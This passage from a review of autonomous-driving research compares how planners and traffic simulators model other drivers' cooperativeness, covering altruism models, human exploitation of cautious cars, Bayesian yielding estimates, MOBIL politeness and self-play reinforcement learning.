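The ranking also depends on what each driver has at stake. Geary and colleagues found that augmented altruism had the smallest area of conflict when neither driver's stake was more than about three times the other's. In the merge, M has four seconds at stake and L has one, and the paper's formulas give a smaller area of conflict for SVO (0.26) than for augmented altruism (0.29). The calculations assume that each driver knows the other's rewards and altruism weight, which a planner usually has to guess.

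### People drive according to what they expect

Geary and colleagues also ran experiments in which they recorded more than 1,400 trajectories from 11 people. Participants used a keyboard to drive at about 5 m/s on a 100-metre road, either changing lanes or staying in the lane that an autonomous car was trying to enter. Before each run, the researchers told them to drive "as if in a rush" or "considerately". The autonomous car was either aggressive or accommodating, and participants did not know which.

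Considerate participants consistently let the autonomous car finish ahead. Participants in a rush finished ahead of an accommodating car and crashed into an aggressive one. The paper presents this as support for models with altruism. But the participants were following instructions, so the experiment shows that people can drive selfishly or considerately when asked, but it doesn't measure how much they care about other drivers without instructions.

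In the follow-up, each participant made another four lane changes after hearing that the autonomous car would be more aggressive, less aggressive, more passive or less passive than they had been, but the car used the same passive controller every time. Participants merged behind it when they thought it was the more aggressive driver, and ahead of it when they thought it was the less aggressive one. Some of them therefore waited for a car that would have let them in, which is the same mistake an overcautious planner makes.

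The experiment by Geary and colleagues supports the conclusion that people's choices depend on what they believe about the other car. Geary and colleagues go further and conclude that people take the other driver's altruism into account, as augmented altruism predicts, but self-interest explains the result just as well. A selfish driver M should go if it thinks the other driver, L, is 99% likely to yield, and wait if it thinks L is 90% likely to yield.

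Those beliefs can be wrong about a real planner too. In *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers*, Scarì, Siebinga and Zgonnikov (2025) put 20 people in linked virtual-reality driving simulators. Participants met each other in half of the merges, and in the rest they met a car controlled by an adapted version of Sadigh and colleagues' leader-follower planner. The researchers told participants that they would only meet each other, so any difference in their reactions came from how the cars drove.

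Collisions occurred in about 3% of merges with the autonomous car and 1% of merges between people, but the difference was not statistically significant. Participants looked at the autonomous car for significantly longer, and less often reported feeling safe after meeting it. One wrote that it "didn't know what he wanted to do". The cars had different colours, and 13 participants noticed differences in how they drove. Of these, five said they responded by taking the initiative, for example by overtaking, while seven became more cautious. A planner that predicted the same response to this driving style from everyone would therefore have been wrong about many of them.

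### Taking advantage of a cautious car

The 95% threshold treats L's probability of yielding as fixed, but drivers may change their behaviour once they learn how autonomous cars drive. A self-interested L who yields only because M might pull out has no reason to yield after recognising M as a car that never pushes in.

Experiments with money suggest that people take advantage of cooperative machines. Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithm exploitation*, had people play games with either another person or an AI. In one game, the first player could trust the second to decide the outcome. The second player could then give both players 70 points, or take 100 and leave the first with nothing. When the first player trusted them, 75% of second players chose the equal split if that player was a person, but only 34% did if it was an AI. The second players had expected people and AIs to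 be about equally trusting, so low expectations of the AI do not explain the difference.

The study also included a game of chicken, which has the same structure as the merge. Of the participants, 69% gave way to a person and 56% to an AI. To test whether people simply wanted to beat the machine, another game made players earn less by getting ahead of a cooperative partner than by cooperating. People cooperated about as often with the AI (80%) as with each other (86%), so selfish gain is a better explanation than rivalry for why fewer people gave way to the AI in chicken.

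The numbers may not apply to real driving, because the games were much less dangerous. In the game of chicken, players who both refused to give way earned nothing. A selfish player did better by pushing on if the other player was more than 40% likely to give way, whereas in the merge M has to be 95% sure that the other driver will give way.

The results also differ between countries. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai et al., 2025) compared the American results with those of 600 participants in Japan. In the trust game, 56% of Japanese second players split the points with an AI and 66% with a person. That difference was not statistically significant and was significantly smaller than the American one. Japanese players who took advantage of an AI also reported feeling guiltier than American players who did so. A planner tuned to drivers in one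 country may therefore expect too much or too little cooperation in another.

*Characterizing Lane-Changing Behavior in Mixed Traffic* (2025) describes a field experiment in which drivers following an autonomous vehicle behaved differently only when they could identify it by sight.

Soni, Reddy and colleagues (2022), in *Behavioral adaptations of human drivers interacting with automated vehicles*, tested whether people on a quiet Dutch road treated a car differently when it looked autonomous. The same professional driver drove the test car throughout, but in some runs it had a fake sensor on the roof and a sticker reading "Self-driving". As it approached at 40 km/h, each of the 18 participants lowered a hand at the last moment when they would have pulled out in front of it. When the car looked autonomous, they accepted significantly smaller gaps in front of it and also left less room after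 overtaking it. Since the car drove much the same in both conditions, the difference probably came from what people believed about it. Signalling with a hand is less risky than pulling out, so the gaps may be smaller than those people would accept in traffic.

Recordings from public roads show a similar difference. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, 2026) uses data from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, to compare 706 cases of a human driver cutting in front of a Waymo car with 3,172 cases of a driver cutting in front of another human driver.

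| | In front of a Waymo car | In front of a human driver |
|---|---|---|
| Median gap behind the car cutting in | 7.58 m | 9.57 m |
| Gaps under 10 m | 68.0% | 51.8% |
| Gaps under 5 m | 9.1% | 14.4% |

The difference in median gaps was about the same when Alhuraish and colleagues compared only cars travelling at similar speeds. But the smallest gaps were less common in front of Waymo cars, which does not fit the simple explanation that drivers bully them. Drivers may accept a moderately small gap because they correctly expect the car to brake smoothly. Waymo cars also tend to leave more room in front of them, which may make such cut-ins possible. The recordings include only the gaps drivers took, not those they turned down, so they cannot be used to distinguish between these explanations.

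Alhuraish and colleagues recommend that autonomous cars allow at least two metres of extra margin when a neighbouring car might cut in. This would make each cut-in safer, but the larger gap could also lead to more of them. If drivers also stop making room for autonomous cars, those cars will spend longer waiting at ramps. Ophelia Deroy, the senior researcher on the 2021 money games, warns in LMU's *Humans are ready to take advantage of benevolent AI* that autonomous cars would then "create their own traffic jams on the side".

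### Making autonomous cars more assertive

An operator can respond by making its cars wait less. In June 2025, *It's Not Your Imagination* (SFist, 2025) described Waymo cars starting to roll at a crosswalk when a pedestrian had nearly finished crossing. That December, *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025) quoted Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, as saying that the company wanted its cars to be "confidently assertive". He said this was necessary to expand the service in San Francisco because overly passive cars disrupt traffic. One passenger had earlier been stuck for several minutes behind a double-parked car while people unloaded furniture from it, but by December Waymo's cars would cross a double yellow line to pass a stopped delivery truck.

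Some of these changes, such as how the cars handle a parked truck, don't involve predicting other drivers. Bindley compares the cars to a nice guy tired of being taken advantage of, but the reason Ludwick gave was disruption to traffic. Waymo reported that its cars had 91% fewer crashes involving serious injury than human drivers over 100 million miles. Those miles include years of more timid driving, so the figure does not show whether assertiveness made the cars more or less safe.

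In the merge, a self-interested L yields if it thinks M might go even one time in 20, so a little assertiveness could have a large effect. Alhuraish and colleagues raise the possibility of making autonomous cars slightly less predictable for this reason. But M would still crash if it went and L failed to yield, and in the simulator study by Scarì and colleagues, participants who met an unpredictable car felt less safe. Moving towards the lane early, while M can still pull back, would show L that M intends to merge and would not rely on surprise.

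A planner's predictions can also become out of date when the autonomous car's driving style changes. Another simulator study, *Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps* (Broaddus, DiPirro et al., 2026), found that people accelerated and braked differently depending on whether an autonomous car yielded, refused to yield or responded to them. If a company trains its predictor on how people reacted to a timid car and then makes the car assertive, it needs new data.

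### Treating cooperativeness as unknown

Instead of assuming that L is cooperative or selfish, a planner can start with a probability and revise it as L moves. Suppose M thinks L is 80% likely to yield. That is below the 95% threshold, so without more information M should wait, at an average cost of 4.8 seconds. Now suppose that 90% of drivers who are going to yield ease off within the next second, compared with 10% of those who are going to continue. If L eases off, the probability of yielding rises to

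$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.9}{0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.1} \approx 97\%$$

and M should go. If L does not ease off, the probability falls to about 31% and M should wait. Watching first reduces M's average loss to 3.1 seconds, not counting the time spent watching. It is therefore worthwhile if it delays M by less than about 1.7 seconds.

Engineers call this kind of problem a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. The planner cannot observe part of the situation, here L's willingness to yield, so it chooses actions according to how probable each possibility is. An exact solution accounts for what the car will learn from each action, so the car may edge forward partly to see how L reacts. Solving the problem exactly takes too much computation for most driving situations, so planners use approximations.

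*Interaction-Aware Behavior Planning for Autonomous Vehicles Validated with Real Traffic Data* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2021) describes a lane-changing planner that uses a classifier, trained on recorded traffic, to estimate the probability that the driver behind the gap will yield. The estimate is based on the cars' positions and speeds, including how far the autonomous car has moved towards the new lane, so the car's own actions can change it. If the probability is above 85%, the planner predicts that the driver will follow the autonomous car. Otherwise, it predicts that the driver will keep following the car already in front.

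The planner also uses different driving parameters for the two cases, taken from 115 recorded merges in which the driver let a car in and 75 in which the driver did not. It searches through possible actions over the next ten seconds, carries out the best one for one second, then searches again. In one simulated run, the autonomous car accelerated to merge ahead, but the human-driven car accelerated too. The autonomous car then slowed down and merged behind.

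The 85% cut-off discards much of the uncertainty that the method is meant to handle, because the planner treats yielding as certain once the estimate passes 85%. In the merge, at an estimate of 85%, M would lose an average of 15 seconds by going and 4.85 seconds by waiting. The planner's huge penalty for collisions doesn't make it more cautious here, because it has ruled out a refusal to yield. Replanning every second gives it a chance to correct the mistake if L's refusal becomes clear before M is committed.

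In 500 simulated trials, the planner merged successfully 99.4% of the time, compared with 87.4% for a version that predicted other cars' motion using the intelligent driver model with standard settings. Both versions used the yielding classifier, so the improvement came from predicting the cars' motion better, not from treating cooperativeness as unknown. The planner also had an advantage because the simulated human drivers followed the same type of model it used for prediction.

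Li and colleagues then tried the planner on 200 recorded merges, and it produced a collision-free path in 190. The other cars apparently followed their recorded paths, so they could not brake for the autonomous car as real drivers might have. The 5 per cent failure rate may therefore be higher than it would be on a road, and the test could not show whether people would have yielded to the car.

Later systems use finer distinctions than whether a driver will yield. *SocialTraj* uses a range of SVO angles, and the intersection planner by Fang and colleagues uses adjustable weights.

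Updating can also give other drivers a new way to take advantage of the car. If L knows that M drops back whenever L speeds up, L can keep M out by accelerating briefly. The planner would then correctly predict that L was not going to yield, although L might have yielded if M had continued to merge.

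## What each assumption predicts for traffic as a whole

A traffic simulator gives every car a driver model, so it applies one assumption about drivers to hundreds of encounters. A small difference between two models can grow across traffic as a whole, because a driver who slows down also delays the cars behind. It can also disappear, because when one driver gains, another often loses.

### The same flow, but different people waiting

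Suppose ten cars in a lane and ten on a ramp all need to enter the same stretch of road, which can take one car every two seconds. The last car gets through after 40 seconds whatever order they go in, but the order determines how long each car waits.

| | Average wait in the lane | Average wait on the ramp | Average for all 20 cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane drivers never yield | 11 s | 31 s | 21 s |
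| Drivers take turns | 20 s | 22 s | 21 s |

The total changes only if the drivers' behaviour affects how quickly cars get through. Suppose each switch between the two queues wastes half a second. Taking turns involves 19 switches, so the last car gets through after 49.5 seconds. If the lane drivers never yield, there is one switch and the last car gets through after 40.5 seconds. A single ten-second standoff between a lane driver and a ramp driver would cancel that advantage.

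Engineers testing autonomous vehicles can adjust a simulator until its traffic flow matches the flow on a real road, but both versions in the table would pass that check. An autonomous car on the ramp would still wait nine seconds longer, on average, in one version than in the other, so a planner that looks competent in the version with the shorter wait could look stuck in the other.

### Considerate drivers on a simulated motorway

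In a 2023 study, Buckman and colleagues used 65 motorway simulations to study how prosocial drivers affect overall traffic. The main experiment had 24 cars, all using the method from the ambulance study, in which each driver at first imagines controlling some of its neighbours. Prosocial drivers had an SVO of 45 degrees, and self-interested drivers had an SVO close to 0. The researchers ran each of ten starting layouts with 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% prosocial drivers. They divided the cars' average speed in each run by their average speed in the same layout with only self-interested drivers.

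The share of prosocial drivers had no statistically significant effect on average speed. Compared with the all-selfish runs, cars were slightly slower when up to half the drivers were prosocial and slightly faster at higher shares, with a small drop again at 100%. Buckman and colleagues suggest that some drivers lost about as much from the extra lane changes and slowing down as others gained. The drop at 100% may have occurred because no self-interested drivers were left to use the room that others made.

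Self-interested drivers went faster as more of the others became prosocial, while the speeds of prosocial drivers hardly changed. The average speed could still stay flat because the group that gained also shrank. At 75% prosocial, only six of the 24 drivers are self-interested, so if each of them went 4% faster, the average would rise by about 1%. In the ambulance simulations, by contrast, everyone made room for one vehicle, and the researchers measured that vehicle's progress.

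Buckman and colleagues also ran eight cars at twice the density, where cooperation lowered speeds. They argue that the cars had no room to take advantage of considerate drivers, who still had to make the effort to cooperate. Eight cars are too few to support firm conclusions about dense traffic, and the result could be different for a long queue.

The main experiment also left little room for traffic to speed up, because the drivers' preferred speeds ranged only from 11.2 to 13.4 m/s (about 40 to 48 km/h). If these speeds were evenly spread and every car began stuck behind the slowest, freeing them all would raise the average speed by only about 10%. Each driver also knew the others' angles, which real drivers have to guess, so cooperation may have gone more smoothly than it would on a road.

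The drivers' utility formula may also have weakened the effect. Like the formula in the ambulance study, it counts a driver's own reward once for every other car. If the sum covers all 23 other cars, a "prosocial" driver gives each other driver's reward only 1/23 of the weight of their own, and would give up one second for another driver only if it saved that driver more than 23 seconds. Such drivers would seldom move over for one person. The result is therefore weak evidence about drivers who treat each neighbour's time as equal to their own.

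### Politeness in a lane-change rule

Many traffic simulators use simple rules instead of solving a game for every car. They often control speed with the intelligent driver model and lane changes with MOBIL ("minimising overall braking induced by lane changes"), which Kesting, Treiber and Helbing introduced in 2007.

MOBIL lets car M change lanes if the change is safe and worthwhile. It counts as safe if the car behind M in the new lane would not have to brake harder than a set limit, typically 4 m/s². It counts as worthwhile if

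$$\tilde a_M - a_M > p\left[(a_L - \tilde a_L) + (a_F - \tilde a_F)\right] + \Delta a$$

L is the car that would be behind M in the new lane, and F is the car behind M in its current lane. $a$ is a car's acceleration if M stays, and $\tilde a$ is its acceleration if M changes lanes. The left side is M's gain, and the square bracket is the combined loss of L and F. The politeness factor $p$, usually between 0 and 0.5, sets how much that loss counts. The threshold $\Delta a$, typically 0.2 m/s², prevents lane changes for trivial gains.

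Suppose M is following a lorry at a steady 18 m/s, with nobody behind. The next lane is clear ahead, but L is 30 metres back, travelling at 20 m/s. Under the intelligent driver model, with the typical values given earlier, M would accelerate at about 0.67 m/s² after changing lanes. L would go from accelerating at 0.64 m/s² to braking at 1.57 m/s², a loss of about 2.2 m/s². The change is safe, and M makes it if

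$$0.67 > 2.2p + 0.2, \quad \text{that is, if} \quad p < 0.21$$

A selfish M therefore pulls out, while an M with a politeness of 0.5 stays behind the lorry.

Politeness can also make a driver change lanes. Suppose the next lane is empty and M would gain nothing by moving over, but F is stuck behind M and could accelerate 1 m/s² harder if M moved. The condition becomes $0 > -p + 0.2$, so M moves aside if $p$ is above 0.2. *Modeling lane-changing decisions with MOBIL* describes how politeness stops drivers from obstructing others for a marginal advantage and lets a "pushy" driver induce a slower one to move. Raising $p$ could therefore increase or reduce the total number of lane changes, depending on the traffic.

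*Effects of Controller Heterogeneity on Autonomous Vehicle Traffic* (2020) equates a positive politeness factor with altruism, zero with egoism and a negative factor with aggressiveness. The factor resembles $\tan(\varphi)$ in the SVO formula, but it weighs accelerations at one moment rather than outcomes over the next several seconds. It also applies only to the driver who is changing lanes, so a simulation can have polite lane-changers but no drivers who slow down to let them in.

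### A bottleneck where selfish drivers absorb the benefit

*When Altruism Meets Autonomy* models a short stretch of motorway where some cars join and others leave. Drivers in the lane beside the ramp who are going straight on can stay among the joining and leaving cars or move to the next lane. Each option brings more delay as more drivers choose it. Self-interested drivers settle into a Wardrop equilibrium, in which nobody can reduce their own delay by switching. The analysis covers cases in which too many drivers move over at this equilibrium.

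The study then replaces some of these drivers with autonomous cars that a central controller directs to minimise everyone's total delay. In one numerical example, total delay did not change until autonomous cars made up about 60% of the drivers facing this choice, then fell to its minimum at about 70%.

This is because human drivers undo what the autonomous cars do. Suppose that 60 out of 100 drivers would stay beside the ramp if all were selfish, but 70 would be best for everyone. If 30 of the 100 cars are autonomous and all of those stay, the lane becomes more crowded, and human drivers move over until the total staying is back to 60. The same happens with more autonomous cars, until 60 of them are staying and no human drivers are left to move over. Additional autonomous cars that stay then raise the total towards 70, but their own delays also rise.

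Even past this threshold, the improvement may be small. In the model, the total delay saved is proportional to the square of the gap between the selfish share and the best share. With the study's fitted values, closing a gap of ten percentage points would save about 1% to 2% of the total.

The study also gives drivers and autonomous cars a mixture of SVO angles. Each type weighs its own delay against the extra delay its choice causes overall. Because each type switches lanes at a different level of crowding, adding autonomous cars can have no effect over several ranges. In one example, total delay began to fall when the share of autonomous cars reached about 75% and levelled off at about 80%, compared with 65% and 70% with only one type of human driver and one type of autonomous car. Autonomous cars that put some weight on their own delay reduced total delay, but not to its minimum, even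 at high shares. Whether considerate cars reduce congestion therefore depends on how many there are and on the angles of all the drivers and cars.

These thresholds come from a model fitted to 415 simulation results and tested on another 320, not from recorded traffic. The fit was close under the original conditions, but average errors reached 11% when speed limits changed. The model is meant for freely flowing traffic and leaves out how queues form, so it is a poor guide to congested traffic.

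### Drivers trained on their own or shared rewards

Other simulators train their drivers by reinforcement learning. A neural network tries out actions, receives a reward based on the results and gradually changes its behaviour to increase that reward. In self-play, copies of the same network drive the other cars, so the traffic changes as the network learns.

*Learning to Simulate Self-Driven Particles System with Coordinated Policy Optimization* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2021) compares drivers trained only on their own reward with drivers trained on a mixture of their own reward and the average reward of nearby cars. An SVO angle sets the weights in the mixture, and the method also adjusts the distribution of angles during training to raise the population's total reward. The table gives the percentage of cars that reached their destinations in five simulated settings, each starting with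 10 to 40 cars.

| Setting | Own reward only | Mixture | Neighbours' reward only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundabout | 70.8% | 73.7% | 65.7% |
| Intersection | 60.5% | 79.0% | 66.8% |
| Toll gate | 82.9% | 86.1% | 57.3% |
| Bottleneck | 72.4% | 79.7% | 71.6% |
| Car park | 61.1% | 65.0% | 6.3% |

The mixture helped most at the intersection, which had no traffic lights. Drivers trained only on their own reward tended to rush into the middle and block one another, while those trained on the mixture yielded and queued. At the roundabout, the improvement was no larger than the typical variation between training runs. Drivers trained only on their neighbours' reward did worst in the car park, where they rarely reached their own destinations.

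When Peng and colleagues trained each driver on the average reward of every car in the simulation, none of the cars succeeded in any setting. The network could not learn which of a driver's actions had affected an average over so many cars, so it never learned to drive. This training failure does not show that drivers who wanted the best for everyone would always fail.

Some of the differences in the table may come from details of the training method. Peng and colleagues also kept the angles close to 0, which gives drivers almost no concern for others, instead of letting the method adjust them. At the intersection, these drivers had a success rate of 70.2% and achieved about half of the full method's improvement over drivers trained only on their own reward. At the toll gate, their success rate was 60.5%, far below that of the self-interested drivers.

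### Cooperation without concern for others

With enough practice, self-interested drivers can learn to merge well. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) used a simulator called Gigaflow to train a network on the equivalent of 9,500 years of driving, roughly 40,000 times as much as in the 2021 study. Each driver's reward depended on its own progress, collisions, comfort, lane-keeping and obedience to signals. The reward weights varied from car to car, so some drivers were cautious and others reckless. No driver had access to another's reward weights or destination.

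The drivers nevertheless learned to take turns in merges and to resolve occasional gridlocks. In one test, an obstruction forced cars from several motorway lanes into one. After a billion training steps, only cars on the right got through, but after 100 billion, all the cars reliably did. The drivers in the 2021 study may therefore have done badly at the bottleneck because they had too little training rather than because they were self-interested.

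In a long simulation with every car set to prioritise safety, Gigaflow's drivers averaged more than 3 million km between incidents. The network also drove one car through 44,097 scenes based on recorded traffic, in which the intelligent driver model controlled the surrounding cars. It had 187 collisions (0.42%), and Cusumano-Towner and colleagues judged that it could have avoided five of them. On a Waymo test of how closely simulated driving resembles human driving, it scored 0.62, better than several systems trained on human data.

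In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) tried a similar approach on a map of Tartu, Estonia, with a much smaller network and less training. They set up 63 encounters in which a car on a main road and a car on a side road would collide if neither changed speed. There were no collisions, so the drivers had learned to settle who went first. But they had not learned the rule that people in Tartu follow, which is that the car on the side road yields, because the car on the main road gave way in 59% of cases. Hiding the lines that marked who should yield changed the result in only one encounter.

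These drivers did worse in traffic that was not made up of copies of themselves. In the recorded scenes, their better network collided in 2.20% of cases, about five times Gigaflow's rate. In another simulator, it sometimes pulled out to overtake, met an oncoming car and stopped, and then neither car moved out of the way. Sisask and colleagues say it failed partly because it relied too much on other vehicles to cooperate.

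Collisions during training also depended on the drivers' penalties for crashing, which were spread evenly between 0 and 1. Pairs in which both drivers had a penalty below 0.1 made up 1% of all pairs but accounted for 8% of collisions. 49% of collisions involved a driver with a penalty that low, although under a fifth of pairs would include such a driver. One reckless driver was enough to raise the risk, and the other driver's caution made little difference. All of these drivers were self-interested, so an SVO angle would not distinguish the dangerous ones from the rest.

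### Conventions that people do not share

Self-play can produce drivers that cooperate well with one another but badly with people. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) trained drivers through self-play with a reward of plus 1 for reaching the destination and minus 1 for a collision or leaving the road. For a second version, they first trained a network to imitate 30 minutes of recorded human driving, then penalised the self-play drivers for departing from that network's choices.

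| | Own reward only | With 30 minutes of human driving |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions among copies | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| Collisions with replayed human traffic | 2.7% | 2.0% |
| Collisions with replayed traffic that were the tested car's fault | 2.1% | 0.7% |
| Realism score | 0.680 | 0.725 |

Drivers trained without human data were nearly three times as likely to collide in replayed human traffic as among copies of themselves. Part of this difference comes from the test, because replayed cars cannot brake to avoid a collision. Collisions that were the tested car's fault are a fairer measure, and training with human data reduced those by two thirds.

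The human data also made the simulated drivers more considerate. They kept longer following distances, cut in less and yielded more at intersections, but took an average of 64 time steps to finish instead of 38. Their rewards still gave no weight to anyone else's outcome, so they had learned these habits only by imitating people. A simulator can therefore reproduce courteous traffic without giving its drivers an SVO angle.

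Cornelisse and colleagues also trained drivers against replayed human traffic. These drivers caused collisions in 0.2% to 0.3% of runs in that traffic, but in 0.8% to 1.2% when the surrounding traffic was copies of themselves. In both experiments, drivers did better in the kind of traffic they had trained in. A good score in a simulator may therefore partly reflect how closely the planner's driving matches that of the simulated drivers.

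*SPACeR* (2025) likewise identifies divergence from human behaviour as one of the main obstacles to using self-play on real roads, and keeps its drivers' behaviour close to that of a larger model of human driving. Training a driver among copies of itself may not be necessary for good results. *DriveZero* (2026) compared a network that controlled only one car during training with versions that also controlled up to ten of the cars around it. The self-play versions averaged between 92.2 and 93.1 across six driving tests, with no consistent advantage over the single-car version, even though they received twice as many training updates. *SHRED* (2026), one of the newest self-play simulators, trains cars, cyclists and pedestrians with separate rewards, which may make the traffic more varied but does not by itself make its conventions match those of human road users.

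### Which traffic predictions depend on the assumption

Predictions about who gains are the most sensitive to what a simulator assumes about drivers. Self-interested drivers benefited from considerate ones in both the 24-car simulations and the bottleneck model, even though total delay often stayed the same. The pattern is more credible because the two models work very differently, but neither study checked it against real traffic. An autonomous car's own travel time in a simulator is therefore less reliable than the average speed of simulated traffic.

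The evidence conflicts on whether drivers need concern for their neighbours to merge well at bottlenecks. Such concern helped in the 2021 training study, but Gigaflow's drivers learned to merge without it. An experiment could separate the effect of motives from the effect of practice by varying only how drivers weigh others' rewards against their own, and training every version for as long as Gigaflow's. It would also need to compare the resulting queues with real ones, since drivers who merge smoothly in a simulator may follow rules that people don't.

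Collision rates changed greatly with how much drivers disliked crashing, in the Tartu simulations and in the artificial close encounters based on Washington traffic. There is less evidence that collision rates depend on drivers' concern for others. The trained populations in the 2021 study crashed less when they shared rewards, but that study has the same problem of limited practice. Near-miss rates are probably at least as sensitive to these preferences, because a driver can leave less room without making contact, but these studies mostly counted collisions.

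Average speed seems to depend least on the choice of assumption in light traffic, where drivers seldom need anything from one another. When the road was fairly empty, even the ambulance travelled equally far among selfish and prosocial drivers. In moderate traffic, the 24-car study found no significant effect on average speed, but its narrow range of preferred speeds would have hidden a modest one. In heavy traffic, where planning depends most on whether other drivers will let the vehicle in, the only direct comparison of average speeds covered here involved eight cars.
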